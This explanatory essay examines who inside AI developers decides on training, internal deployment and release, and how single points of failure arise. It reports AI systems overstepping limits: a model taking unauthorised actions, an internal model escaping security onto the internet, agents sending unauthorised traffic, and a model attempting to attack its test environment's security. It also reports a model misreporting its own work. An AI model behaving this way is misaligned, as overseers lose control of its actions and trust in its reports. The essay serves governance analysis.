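# Internal authority over AI releases and single points of failure

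## Which decisions are at stake, and what a single point of failure is

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the Chinese developer Moonshot build AI models that can write software, carry out research and find weaknesses in computer systems. They largely decide for themselves whether to train such a model, who may use it and whether to let anyone download it. Internal authority over AI releases is the power within a company to approve or refuse these steps, and to carry out either decision. The best-known dispute over it came in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. By September 2026, six AI companies had signed a voluntary accord with US president Donald Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

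### What "release" runs together

The word "release" can cover several decisions, as an announcement by Anthropic on 30 November 2026 shows. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the company had moved the early training of its next model from November to January, set a 14-day wait before its researchers may use a newly trained model to work on future ones, and paused the general release of new advanced models after continuing to release them for several months. Anthropic could have made any of these decisions without the others.

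*Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) splits access into three questions: which part of the model someone gets (its outputs, code or weights), what they may do with it, and which group they belong to, from staff and auditors to the general public. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run it. The table below adds the steps before and after access, for a total of eight decisions. Companies differ in who makes these decisions, so the middle column gives only the usual pattern.

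| Decision | Who typically acts | Can the company undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Start or continue a training run | Chief executive and research leaders; engineers operate the run | Yes, at a cost in time and computing |
| Deploy internally | Research and engineering leaders | In part: access can end, but the model's work remains |
| Give limited access | Executives choose the partners; product and safety staff set the terms | Largely: the company can close accounts |
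| Give general access | Chief executive or senior leadership, on the advice of safety staff | Largely, though many more people have used the model by then |
| Publish the weights | Senior leadership; a few staff make the upload | No |
| Copy the weights to a partner | Executives sign the contract; infrastructure staff make the transfer | Only if the partner deletes every copy |
| Change a live model's instructions or safeguards | Product, safety and engineering staff | Yes, but the answers already given stand |
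| Withdraw a model | Chief executive, sometimes under a government order | Yes: the company can restore it |

A training run lasts for weeks or months, so the decision to continue comes up again every day. A developer can stop a run partway. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic halted the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that came to light in late July 2026, including one in which its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September, after an internal model got past security safeguards and onto the internet, and that the company spoke of a competitive disadvantage. It is harder to learn who gives such orders. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's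 chief executive, announced that the company had put off its next run, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), but a chief executive may announce a decision that others took or could have blocked.

Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company, whether or not it is ever released to the public. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) concentrates on models that do privileged work, such as AI research, producing training data or maintaining the company's own infrastructure. This work can begin early; Anthropic's staff, for example, used the company's Mythos model widely during the later stages of its development. A model with unintended aims, or one that an intruder has tampered with, could plant vulnerabilities in code or corrupt its successor's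 training data, and switching it off afterwards would not undo this. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that outsiders know far less about how companies decide on internal use than about how they decide on external release. Some researchers suspect that many companies have no real procedure for deciding on internal use.

Limited and general access can differ more in the audience and the safeguards than in the model. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Pulls Back Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Models* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic kept Claude Mythos 5 for participants in Project Glasswing, a programme for selected companies and research partners. The public got Claude Fable 5, which passes questions on sensitive topics such as biology and cybersecurity to another model. Company rules describe the decision on general access more fully than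 any other. At Amazon, for example, senior leaders review the safeguards report before a "go/no-go decision", according to company rules quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). A refusal at this point is relatively easy to reverse, because the company can still release the model a month later. OpenAI held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September 2026 because it fell short on staying within the scope of its instructions, the company's head of safety systems told CBS News in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

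A developer cannot take back published weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that there is no way to roll back every copy, or to make sure that every copy receives safety updates. The scale in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* runs from fully closed models through paid access to downloadable weights, which users run on their own machines, and then to weights, data and code together. Hosted access and publication are separate decisions, even where a company intends both. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), Moonshot opened hosted access to its Kimi K3 model at once and published the weights eleven days later, OpenAI took 264 days from announcing GPT-2 to publishing its largest weights, and there was no gap for Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss. The gap is the last period in which the developer can learn from public use and still change its mind. Kembery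 and colleagues conclude that a poor access decision made anywhere creates risks everywhere, indefinitely. Some of the harm may come slowly, since many people who can download a large model lack the hardware to run it, but the developer cannot recall the weights in the meantime.

A copy of the model held by a partner, such as a cloud provider, falls between hosted access and publication. The developer can require the partner by contract to delete the copy, but then has to trust the partner or inspect its machines. If someone steals the copy and posts it, the result is the same as publication.

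Changes to a live model attract less notice because no new model appears. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, one safeguard weakened the model's answers to certain requests about building advanced AI, without any notice to the user. The company had disclosed this on page 13 of a 319-page document. According to *Grounded*, from the newsletter aicentral, developers found the behaviour within hours, and within two days Anthropic had apologised and promised to make every such substitution visible. The quick correction is reassuring, but someone could make a bad change just as quickly.

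### Two directions of failure

In engineering, a single point of failure is a part whose breakdown brings down a whole system. In a company, the part may be a person, a body or a piece of software, and it is a single point of failure if its error, absence, bad faith or capture by another interest is enough to defeat a safeguard. A person may be *sufficient* for a harmful action, meaning nobody else has to agree to it, or *necessary* to stop one, meaning it continues unless that person acts.

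In a hypothetical case of the harmful action, Dana, an infrastructure engineer, has an account that can copy model weights to outside servers. A partner company is pressing for its copy, and she starts the transfer, believing the lawyers have signed the contract. They have not signed it, the partner's servers are poorly protected, and the system does not require a second person to approve the transfer.

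In an invented case of the missing stop, a company's rules allow only the head of safety, Marcus, to suspend a live model. On a Saturday, the staff on duty see that the model is helping someone break into hospital networks. Marcus is on a nine-hour flight and has no deputy. Everyone who knows about the problem agrees that the model should go offline, but it stays online until he lands.

Neither Dana nor Marcus meant any harm, and replacing them with wiser people would help only a little. Fixing one fault can also easily cause the other. Suppose the company responds to Dana's mistake by requiring two signatures for every operation on a model. If suspending a model counts as an operation, two people can now each block a stop by being absent, where before only one could. A company therefore has to consider separately, for each decision, how many people it takes to go ahead and how many it takes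 to halt.

### What a right to decide consists of

Those numbers depend on what kind of right each person holds. An adviser makes recommendations that the decision-maker may ignore. An approver has to say yes before anything happens. The holder of a veto can stop an action without anyone's agreement, and someone with a power of reversal can undo it after another person has decided. A release has to wait if an approver is away, but it goes ahead if the holder of a veto is away. Two companies could therefore each report that their board "can stop a release", yet if the board failed to meet, the release would wait at one company and go ahead at the other.

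OpenAI's guidelines of December 2023 combined several of these rights. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Board Can Overrule CEO on Safety of New AI Releases*, a safety team was to report each month to a new advisory group, which would send recommendations to Altman and the board. Altman and his leadership team could decide on a release, and the board could reverse their decision. The right to reverse a decision only helps if the decision can still be undone. A board that learns of a hosted product a week late can still order its withdrawal, but once the company has published a model's weights, the board can't undo the release and would have had to veto it beforehand.

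*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard, which does not count warning, auditing or recommending as control. Under this standard, a person has control only if they can detect that something is badly wrong, contest the decision, halt the system and undo what it has done, and would personally face consequences for failing to act. The paper's model is the poll before a rocket launch, in which each station answers in turn and one "no-go" holds the rocket. An incident at OpenAI shows why the definition includes detection. In May 2026 its engineers noticed some unauthorised network traffic from AI agents under test, but they did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. Before the audit, anyone with a right to stop would have had no grounds to use it.

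Formal authority is what the rules allow a person to do, and technical ability is what that person's account can do. People often have one without the other. Dana was able to copy the weights but had no authority to approve the copy. A board is usually in the opposite position, because its directors can vote to halt a release but none of them has a login that would halt it.

The withdrawal of Fable 5 shows that the same separation applies to governments. On 12 June 2026, three days after the launch, US officials ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic had to disable both models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time, and by 9:59 pm requests to the models returned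 errors, as aicentral noted. An order with the force of law took up to four hours and 38 minutes to take effect, even though the company obeyed it while disputing the reasons for it. A board that wants to overrule a chief executive also depends on staff to carry out its decision, with the added difficulty that the staff report to the chief executive.

Rosenbacke and colleagues draw a related distinction between technical and institutional control. Technical control is whether anyone can monitor or stop an AI system. Institutional control is whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that someone should do so. The paper argues that a working off-switch protects nobody unless such people exist. The authority to stop a model also has no effect if the people with access to the system do not carry out the order.

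### The bodies involved and the four views

The chief executive runs the company, answers for its commercial results and usually takes the final decision to release. A safety advisory group reviews test results and safeguards and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) advises the company's leadership but does not make the decision. A board committee is a small group of directors with a defined task. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the OpenAI nonprofit's board oversees safety decisions and can halt a release. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) has no financial stake in the company. It elects and removes a majority of the directors, so it influences any one release indirectly, through the directors it elects.

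The security team guards the weights, hands out accounts and watches for intruders. Its members often have more technical ability than anyone else in the company, but they report to executives whose orders they might one day have to refuse. An outside evaluator works for another organisation and tests the company's models or safeguards. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of the evaluation group METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has begun to work with evaluators embedded in the company and has committed to giving them access like an employee's. The blogger thezvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not fully delivered that access, partly because they want to protect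 their intellectual property.

People disagree about who should make these decisions. Some favor a single accountable executive, because one person can decide quickly and everyone knows who is responsible. Others want an independent board or trust to have a veto, because they think an executive whose company gains from a release is badly placed to judge its dangers. A third view, rooted in security engineering, is that no one, including the chief executive, should be able to act alone, and that the company's systems should enforce this. A fourth is that the company should not have the final say, since much of the harm from a mistake would fall on people outside it.

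Much of the disagreement is about questions that evidence can help answer. Can someone with a formal right to refuse a release still use it when investors, employees and competitors are all pushing for release? Do additional approvers catch mistakes, or does each rely on the others to look? Is a decision at release too late, given that the company may already have been using the model internally for months? How could an outsider tell whether a safeguard works or is only written down?

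## The view that one accountable executive should decide

The first argument for a single decision-maker is that it makes clear who is responsible. If a chief executive approves a release and the model then helps someone attack a power grid, the board, the courts and the public know whose judgement failed, and the executive knows this when making the decision. On a committee of seven, each member can assume that the others have read the test results more closely, and can mention private doubts afterwards. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to hold any of them responsible.

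The evidence for and against a release comes from many parts of a company. Testers know what the model can do, security staff know how well the company guards the weights, lawyers know what the law requires, and sales staff know which customers are waiting. Each group is likely to overvalue its own evidence. The chief executive is often the only person they all report to, and so the only one who can compare what they know.

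Written rules cannot settle this comparison. Anthropic's 2023 policy tied stricter safeguards to capability levels set in advance. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company admitted that these levels had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were still ambiguous, especially because stronger models exist by the time such a long study finishes. Someone has to decide even when the tests are inconclusive, which is a good reason to know who that person is.

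In an emergency, one person can suspend a model as soon as they hear of a problem, whereas a committee has to find a quorum. Marcus, the head of safety on the nine-hour flight, was also one person, but his company's fault was that it had named no deputy. A company can name one and still have a single person hold the decision at any given time. An executive with clear authority can also refuse a launch quickly, even when several departments have spent months working towards the date.

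On this view, the executive can still take advice, as long as the advice is not binding. OpenAI has published a detailed version of such an arrangement.

### From test results to a decision at OpenAI

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, concerns "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The company tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing risk, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon, and Critical if it creates an unprecedented kind of threat. A High model must have sufficient safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and a Critical model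 must have them during development.

The process covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to deploy externally and some agents that only its own staff will use. A significant change to an existing model, such as publishing its weights, can start the process again. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of leaders from across the company, settles doubtful cases.

Staff first run automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses requests on safety grounds, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of it. For each test, OpenAI has set in advance a score that indicates the model may have crossed a threshold. Staff submit the results in a Capabilities Report to SAG, which considers the scores but is not bound by them. SAG can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for deeper research, such as expert attacks on the model or a laboratory study.

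If the model has crossed a threshold, a second document becomes important. The Safeguards Report lists the ways in which the deployment could lead to severe harm, the safeguards against each, and the evidence that they work. It also contains an estimate of the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. SAG then has three possible responses:

1. It is confident that the safeguards are sufficient, and recommends deployment.
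2. It asks for further evaluation of the safeguards.
3. It finds the safeguards insufficient, and recommends different conditions for the deployment, or more or better safeguards.

The list does not include an outright recommendation to abandon the release, though the third response could have the same effect as long as the safeguards fell short. OpenAI also expects SAG to keep its requests as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still reducing the risk.

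All of SAG's recommendations go to "OpenAI Leadership", which the framework defines as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. This person makes the final decision on whether to go ahead and accepts any residual risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can review the decision, and the board may reverse it or order a different course.

### What Appendix B gives the chief executive

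Appendix B sets out on a single page who holds which right. OpenAI Leadership appoints SAG's members and chair. Members serve for one year, after which leadership may reappoint them. The chair makes any final decision that SAG needs to make, and OpenAI expects the role to rotate, with leadership appointing each chair. Leadership is also responsible for providing the resources to carry out the framework. It can make decisions without SAG's participation, and SAG "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'".

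SAG approves the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm, and judges whether a model has crossed a threshold. But it only advises on the release itself, which can go ahead even if SAG fails to meet.

The rule against filibusters has a sensible reason behind it, since SAG could otherwise block a decision by failing to reach a conclusion, which would give it a veto that nobody intended. The need for speed also supports the rule when leadership wants to suspend a dangerous model, which shouldn't have to wait for a committee. It gives far less support for releasing a model before SAG has finished, because a release can usually wait a week, and Appendix B already has a fast track that lets SAG process urgent reports quickly. OpenAI could have let leadership act without SAG only to stop or restrict a model, but Appendix B makes no such distinction.

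OpenAI may soon replace this text. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, the company announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. The other changes concerned monitoring, earlier safeguards during development and research into how its models reason. Axios reported no change to who decides. OpenAI does not appear to have published a rewritten framework by early December. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes safety measures during research, internal deployment and external deployment but does not replace the framework. The April 2025 version therefore seems to be OpenAI's latest full public statement of decision rights.

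A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union. It sets a much lower threshold for the harms it covers, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. In it, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels. The board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees these risks for the purposes of EU law. However, the document refers readers back to Appendix B for details of how the company governs deployment.

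### Who decides at other developers

Anthropic gives the decision to two people. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the company's experts draft a Risk Report on its models and collect comments from colleagues and usually from outsiders. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also has a section for a review of the misalignment risk assessment by Claude, the company's own model. The report then goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who together decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and how to proceed with development and deployment. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) afterwards.

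The Responsible Scaling Officer is the staff member accountable for carrying out the policy. The officer approves relevant training and deployment decisions, checks that major contracts such as deployment partnerships comply with the policy, interprets the policy where it is unclear, and receives reports of violations. In October 2024, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, took over the post from Sam McCandlish, another co-founder. A co-founder can probably contradict a chief executive more easily than a junior compliance officer could, but a chief science officer has a stake in the research that the policy might delay.

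Two signatures are not enough when a decision to move forward relies heavily on an argument from marginal risk, which is that a model adds little danger because other developers' models already pose much the same danger. The board and the LTBT must then both explicitly approve the Risk Report. The extra check makes sense here because a company under competitive pressure will find this argument especially tempting.

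Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and may release several models in between. It has to publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, but the four-party approval applies to Risk Reports. For a release between reports, the policy's main safeguard is the officer's duty to approve deployment decisions.

The policy requires the board's approval for some decisions to move forward with a model, but not for any decision to pause. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it considers this appropriate. The November pause on general releases was such a decision.

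In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi wrote that few commitments in the new policy matter, and that these include the points at which executives, the board and the LTBT can block a major advance. He objected that Anthropic can change the text at any time, so everything rests on trust. The objection is fair from an outsider's position, but the chief executive cannot change the text alone, because the board must approve every revision after consulting the LTBT.

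Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft published frameworks in 2025 that contained much less about decision rights. Google DeepMind's is the clearest case of decision by committee, since internal councils gave approval. Microsoft's arrangement was close to OpenAI's, with executive officers or their delegates making the final decision. At Meta, a leadership team approved releases. The framework had no separate approver for publishing weights, although Meta had published the weights of its Llama models. xAI's framework provided for staff who would each be responsible for a particular risk, but it did not identify who would approve a release. Companies revise these documents often, so later versions may differ from the last four rows of the table.

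| Developer | Who advises | Who decides | Who can reverse the decision | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | SAG | Chief executive or a designee | The board | Who made a particular decision; whether the board hears of it before the release |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Experts who draft the Risk Report; internal and some external reviewers | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; also the board and LTBT if marginal risk plays a major role | No stated procedure; the board and LTBT receive the decision promptly | What happens if the two disagree; who appoints the officer |
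| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Staff who prepare the safety case | An internal council | No stated procedure | Which council decides in a given case; whether the chief executive can overrule it |
| Meta, 2025 | Research and product teams; other reviewers as needed | A leadership team | No stated procedure | Who belongs to the team; whether publishing weights needs further approval |
| xAI, 2025 | Staff who own particular risks | Not identified | No stated procedure | Who gives the final approval |
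| Microsoft, 2025 | Staff who assess the model and recommend a course | Executive officers or their delegates | No stated procedure, beyond general board oversight | Which officer decided |

A board can normally overrule the company's executives even if the safety framework doesn't provide for it. But if the framework states no procedure, the directors would have to work one out during the dispute.

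### The two Astra decisions

In 2026 OpenAI approved one model after a serious warning and refused to approve another. The first case began on the evening of 6 August, when OpenAI concluded from several days of tests that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in an unreleased model called Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It tightened its security controls, paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

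On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold, but that the model's safeguards were sufficient for release. The first announcement had come only 25 days earlier.

The evidence of Astra's capability was strong. It got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. During this test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In trials with human experts, it built an attack that broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the underlying computer.

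The evidence for the safeguards was harder to turn into a decision. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also tested whether the models would cheat, by giving them extremely hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests in one simulated environment, and Astra never did.

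A refusal rate of 91.5% means that the model itself failed to refuse 8.5% of the requests. OpenAI had other defences, including automated filters and closer monitoring of risky accounts, and it planned to limit advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first. No formula could determine from these figures whether to release the model, so somebody had to judge that the remaining risk was acceptable. OpenAI then released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

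Under Appendix B, the decision belonged to Altman or someone he had designated, but it is not publicly known who made it. Both announcements use "we" throughout and don't name a decision-maker. They also don't mention SAG, so the public cannot tell what SAG recommended or whether leadership followed the recommendation.

The standard that the decision-maker applied is also unclear. OpenAI's guideline in its April 2025 framework was to halt further development of a model with Critical cybersecurity capability until the company had specified what safeguards would be sufficient. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but Astra reached it while the update was apparently still unfinished. OpenAI may well have set a standard internally, and in September it did say that the safeguards had to cover both malicious users and harmful actions by the model itself.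 But if it set the standard during those weeks, it already had a model that it would judge by that standard. The phrase "go or no-go" greatly understates the power of an executive who can both define "sufficient" and declare that a model has reached it.

The second case is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back later in September. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, told CBS News that besides having trouble staying within scope, the model fell short in how it told users about the work it had done. Jain described a trade-off, in that a model that keeps strictly within its scope may give up as soon as a task becomes difficult. Jain called this "laziness", and GPT-6.1 Astra did better on it than earlier models. Supporters of a single decision-maker have this kind of mixed evidence in mind, where a model is better in one respect and not good enough in others.

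Jain explained the decision but may not have made it. It is also unclear which procedure applied. The Preparedness Framework covers this sort of fault if it could lead to severe harm, for instance if a model with Astra's hacking skills ignored the limits of its task. But OpenAI could equally have treated the fault as an ordinary product quality problem, in which case SAG might have had no part in the decision.

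The refusal does count in favour of OpenAI's arrangement, since it shows that the company can hold back a finished model. How much it counts depends on how much money OpenAI gave up. Holding back an incremental successor probably cost less than holding back GPT-6 Astra would have, because OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra in the meantime.

The main attraction of the single-executive view is that everyone knows whom to blame, but the public doesn't know who decided in either case. The words "or a person designated by them" make this worse, because the designee could be anyone from the head of research to the head of product. A defender can reply that a chief executive remains answerable for whatever a designee does, and inside the company this may well be enough. OpenAI could easily fix the problem for outsiders. It already undertakes to publish its reasons for major deployment decisions,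 and it could add the name of the person who accepted the residual risk, what SAG recommended, and whether that person followed the recommendation.

### Advisers whom the executive appoints

The main objection to the arrangement is that an executive who chooses the advisers can choose people who will agree. This can happen without bad faith, because most people think well of colleagues who share their judgement. A chief executive who is too confident about a model may appoint others who are too confident in the same way. SAG's one-year terms add some pressure, even if nobody makes a threat, because a member who recommends against an important release knows that leadership will decide within a year whether to reappoint them.

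If the objection is right, it also weakens the argument that the executive sees all the evidence. A chief executive reads reports on a biological weapons evaluation rather than the raw test results, and the people who write or review those reports have some freedom in what to emphasise. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause defeats several supposedly independent checks at once. Here the cause would be the executive's misjudgement, which could affect the choice of advisers, the money for testing and the final decision.

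The organisation of the staff below SAG matters for the same reason. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, covered a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI said that the team remained. Whichever account is right, under Appendix B the leadership that decides on releases also controls the resources for this work.

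One reply is that choosing advisers is part of being responsible, because an executive who has to work with somebody else's choices may stop listening to them and can blame them afterwards. This argument has some force for ordinary business decisions, where a company can dismiss an executive who chose badly and recover from the damage. It is weaker where the harm, as OpenAI defines it, starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, because holding someone responsible afterwards repairs very little. Responsibility then helps mainly by making the executive more careful beforehand, which is harder when advisers are reluctant to disagree.

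Another reply is that overruling the advisers leaves a record. OpenAI promises to document SAG's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and SAG's recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive information. Anthropic goes further and shares the complete Risk Report with at least 200 employees. It also accepts anonymous reports of violations, and at least one board member must receive any report about the Responsible Scaling Officer. An executive who ignored a clear warning could therefore expect many colleagues to find out, but these records help only if the advisers gave the warning.

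Anthropic's requirement for a second signature guards more directly against one person's overconfidence. If the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must both approve a release, neither can make the decision alone, and the public still has only two offices to hold responsible. How much protection this gives depends on whether the officer can refuse without losing their job. The policy does not make clear who appoints or dismisses the officer, so an outsider cannot tell whether the officer is independent of the chief executive.

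A company could also leave the final decision with the chief executive but give leadership less control over SAG. For example, the board could choose SAG's chair, members could serve longer terms, or leadership could need the board's consent to remove a member before the end of a term. Leadership could still be allowed to act without SAG to stop or restrict a model, but not to release one. The executive would still see the evidence, act quickly in an emergency and answer for the result. These changes would meet much of the objection, and supporters of the single-executive view would seem to lose nothing by accepting them.

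Defenders of the present rules can point out that the board already has the power to reverse any decision the executive makes. Appendix B gives the SSC "visibility into processes" and the right to ask for reports, but it does not require leadership to tell the board about a release beforehand. The directors might therefore learn of a bad decision too late, and even if they learned in time, they would have to be willing to overrule the chief executive who made it.

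## The view that an independent board or trust should hold a veto

A release earns money for its developer, but most of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who have never dealt with that company. Economists call such a cost an externality. Suppose a release would earn a developer $5 billion but has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the release is a bad bet for the world. But a company cannot lose more than it is worth. If this one is worth $300 billion, its expected loss is at most $3 billion, so its owners would still expect to gain at least $2 billion from the release.

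A chief executive who cares about the public can still misjudge the risk of a release, because people whose shares and reputation depend on a launch tend to find reassuring evidence more convincing. Supporters of an independent veto conclude that whoever gains from a release should not have the final say on its risk. The executive would still run the company, but people with a different duty and no stake in the launch could block it.

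An ordinary board is not independent enough to hold the veto. Stockholders elect the directors and can remove or sue them, and companies often pay directors in shares. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published in 2023, these arrangements push directors towards the stockholders' financial interests, and they serve the public worse as externalities grow. A director with no job at the company is independent of management in the usual sense, but may still answer to investors who profit from the release.

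A veto is also a limited power. Its holder cannot launch a model or choose a partner, so the direct result of using it badly is a delay. Delays have drawbacks, especially if the model would have helped people or a less careful competitor gains customers in the meantime. But a company can reverse a delay at any time, unlike the publication of a model's weights.

### Three powers that are easy to confuse

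Companies and journalists often describe a board or trust as "overseeing" safety. They may mean that it chooses and removes directors, that it reviews the process by asking for reports and questioning the people who ran the tests, or that it can stop a particular release.

Suppose an independent body learns on Tuesday that a model due for release on Friday may be dangerous. If it has a veto, it can halt the release. If it can only review the process, it can demand the test results and object. If it can only choose directors, it has to persuade the current directors to act, or replace them and hope the new ones order a halt by Friday.

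Over several years, the power to choose directors may matter most, because the board appoints the chief executive and can rewrite the company's policies. If a committee has a veto but no say over who sits on the board, the directors could abolish the veto. The table compares OpenAI's nonprofit and Anthropic's trust with a company in which one founder holds most of the votes.

| Power | OpenAI's nonprofit | Anthropic's trust | Company with one controlling founder |
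|---|---|---|---|
| Choose and remove directors | All directors of the commercial company | Four of seven directors | The founder decides |
| Review the safety process | Yes, through the SSC | Yes, through briefings and outside reviews of Risk Reports | Directors whom the founder can replace |
| Stop a particular release | Yes, through the SSC | Only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk | Directors whom the founder can replace |

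### What OpenAI promised California and Delaware

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later set up a commercial business under the nonprofit's control. In 2024 it planned to end that control. Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, opened a review. Under Delaware law, her office represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the beneficiaries of OpenAI's nonprofit are "all of humanity". After pressure from Jennings and Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, OpenAI kept the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in charge. It turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors balance a stated public purpose against the financial interests of stockholders.

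The conditions are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October, and in a parallel statement that Delaware issued the next day. The nonprofit's board alone appoints the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The nonprofit must give California at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to any change that would end its sole right to appoint them.

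The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) holds the other two powers. It belongs to the nonprofit, not to the company, and it reviews how OpenAI develops and deploys models. It can require measures to reduce risk, up to halting a release, even "where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release", so it does not have to show that the model crossed a threshold or that staff broke a rule. This matters because OpenAI's Preparedness Framework concerns three kinds of capability and very severe harm, and a model could pass every test in it and still be dangerous in a way nobody had anticipated.

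It is less clear whether a release has to wait for the committee. Under one clause of the memorandum, a contract between the nonprofit and the company is to give the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. Another clause confirms the SSC's authority to halt a release. Only the approval right would make a release wait if the committee failed to meet. Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework suggests that the SSC can only halt releases, since it lets the chief executive decide and the SSC review the decision, but OpenAI wrote it before the agreements. The contract would probably settle the matter. OpenAI agreed to give California a copy but has not published the wording, and Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, has complained about this.

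California can take a dispute over the memorandum to a court in San Francisco, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the state's consent. The SSC's authority has less protection, because the nonprofit must tell California in advance about any material change to it, but the memorandum does not require the state to agree.

### A duty to consider only the mission

Under the company's certificate of incorporation, directors may consider only OpenAI's mission when they deal with safety and security. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Directors may not weigh stockholders' financial interests in these decisions, and the same rule applies to SSC members. This goes further than the usual duty in a public benefit corporation, where directors have to balance profit against other interests.

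How much the rule achieves depends on which decisions count as safety and security. Suppose OpenAI brings a launch forward by six weeks to match a competitor, which leaves less time for testing. The directors could consider revenue if management called this a commercial decision, but not if management called it a safety decision. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not publicly explained how it distinguishes the two, so outsiders cannot tell how far the rule or the SSC's approval right extends.

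The mission can also support a release. A director may sincerely believe that humanity benefits from getting a powerful medical research model sooner, or that OpenAI must stay ahead of less careful companies. The duty rules out one bad reason for releasing a model, but the directors must still judge the risk, so it matters a great deal who they are.

### The overlapping boards and Paul Christiano

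For most of the first year, every director of the nonprofit except Zico Kolter, who chairs the SSC, also sat on the company's board. A director on both boards might support a launch on behalf of the company and then have to decide whether the nonprofit should stop it. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026) that with so many shared directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

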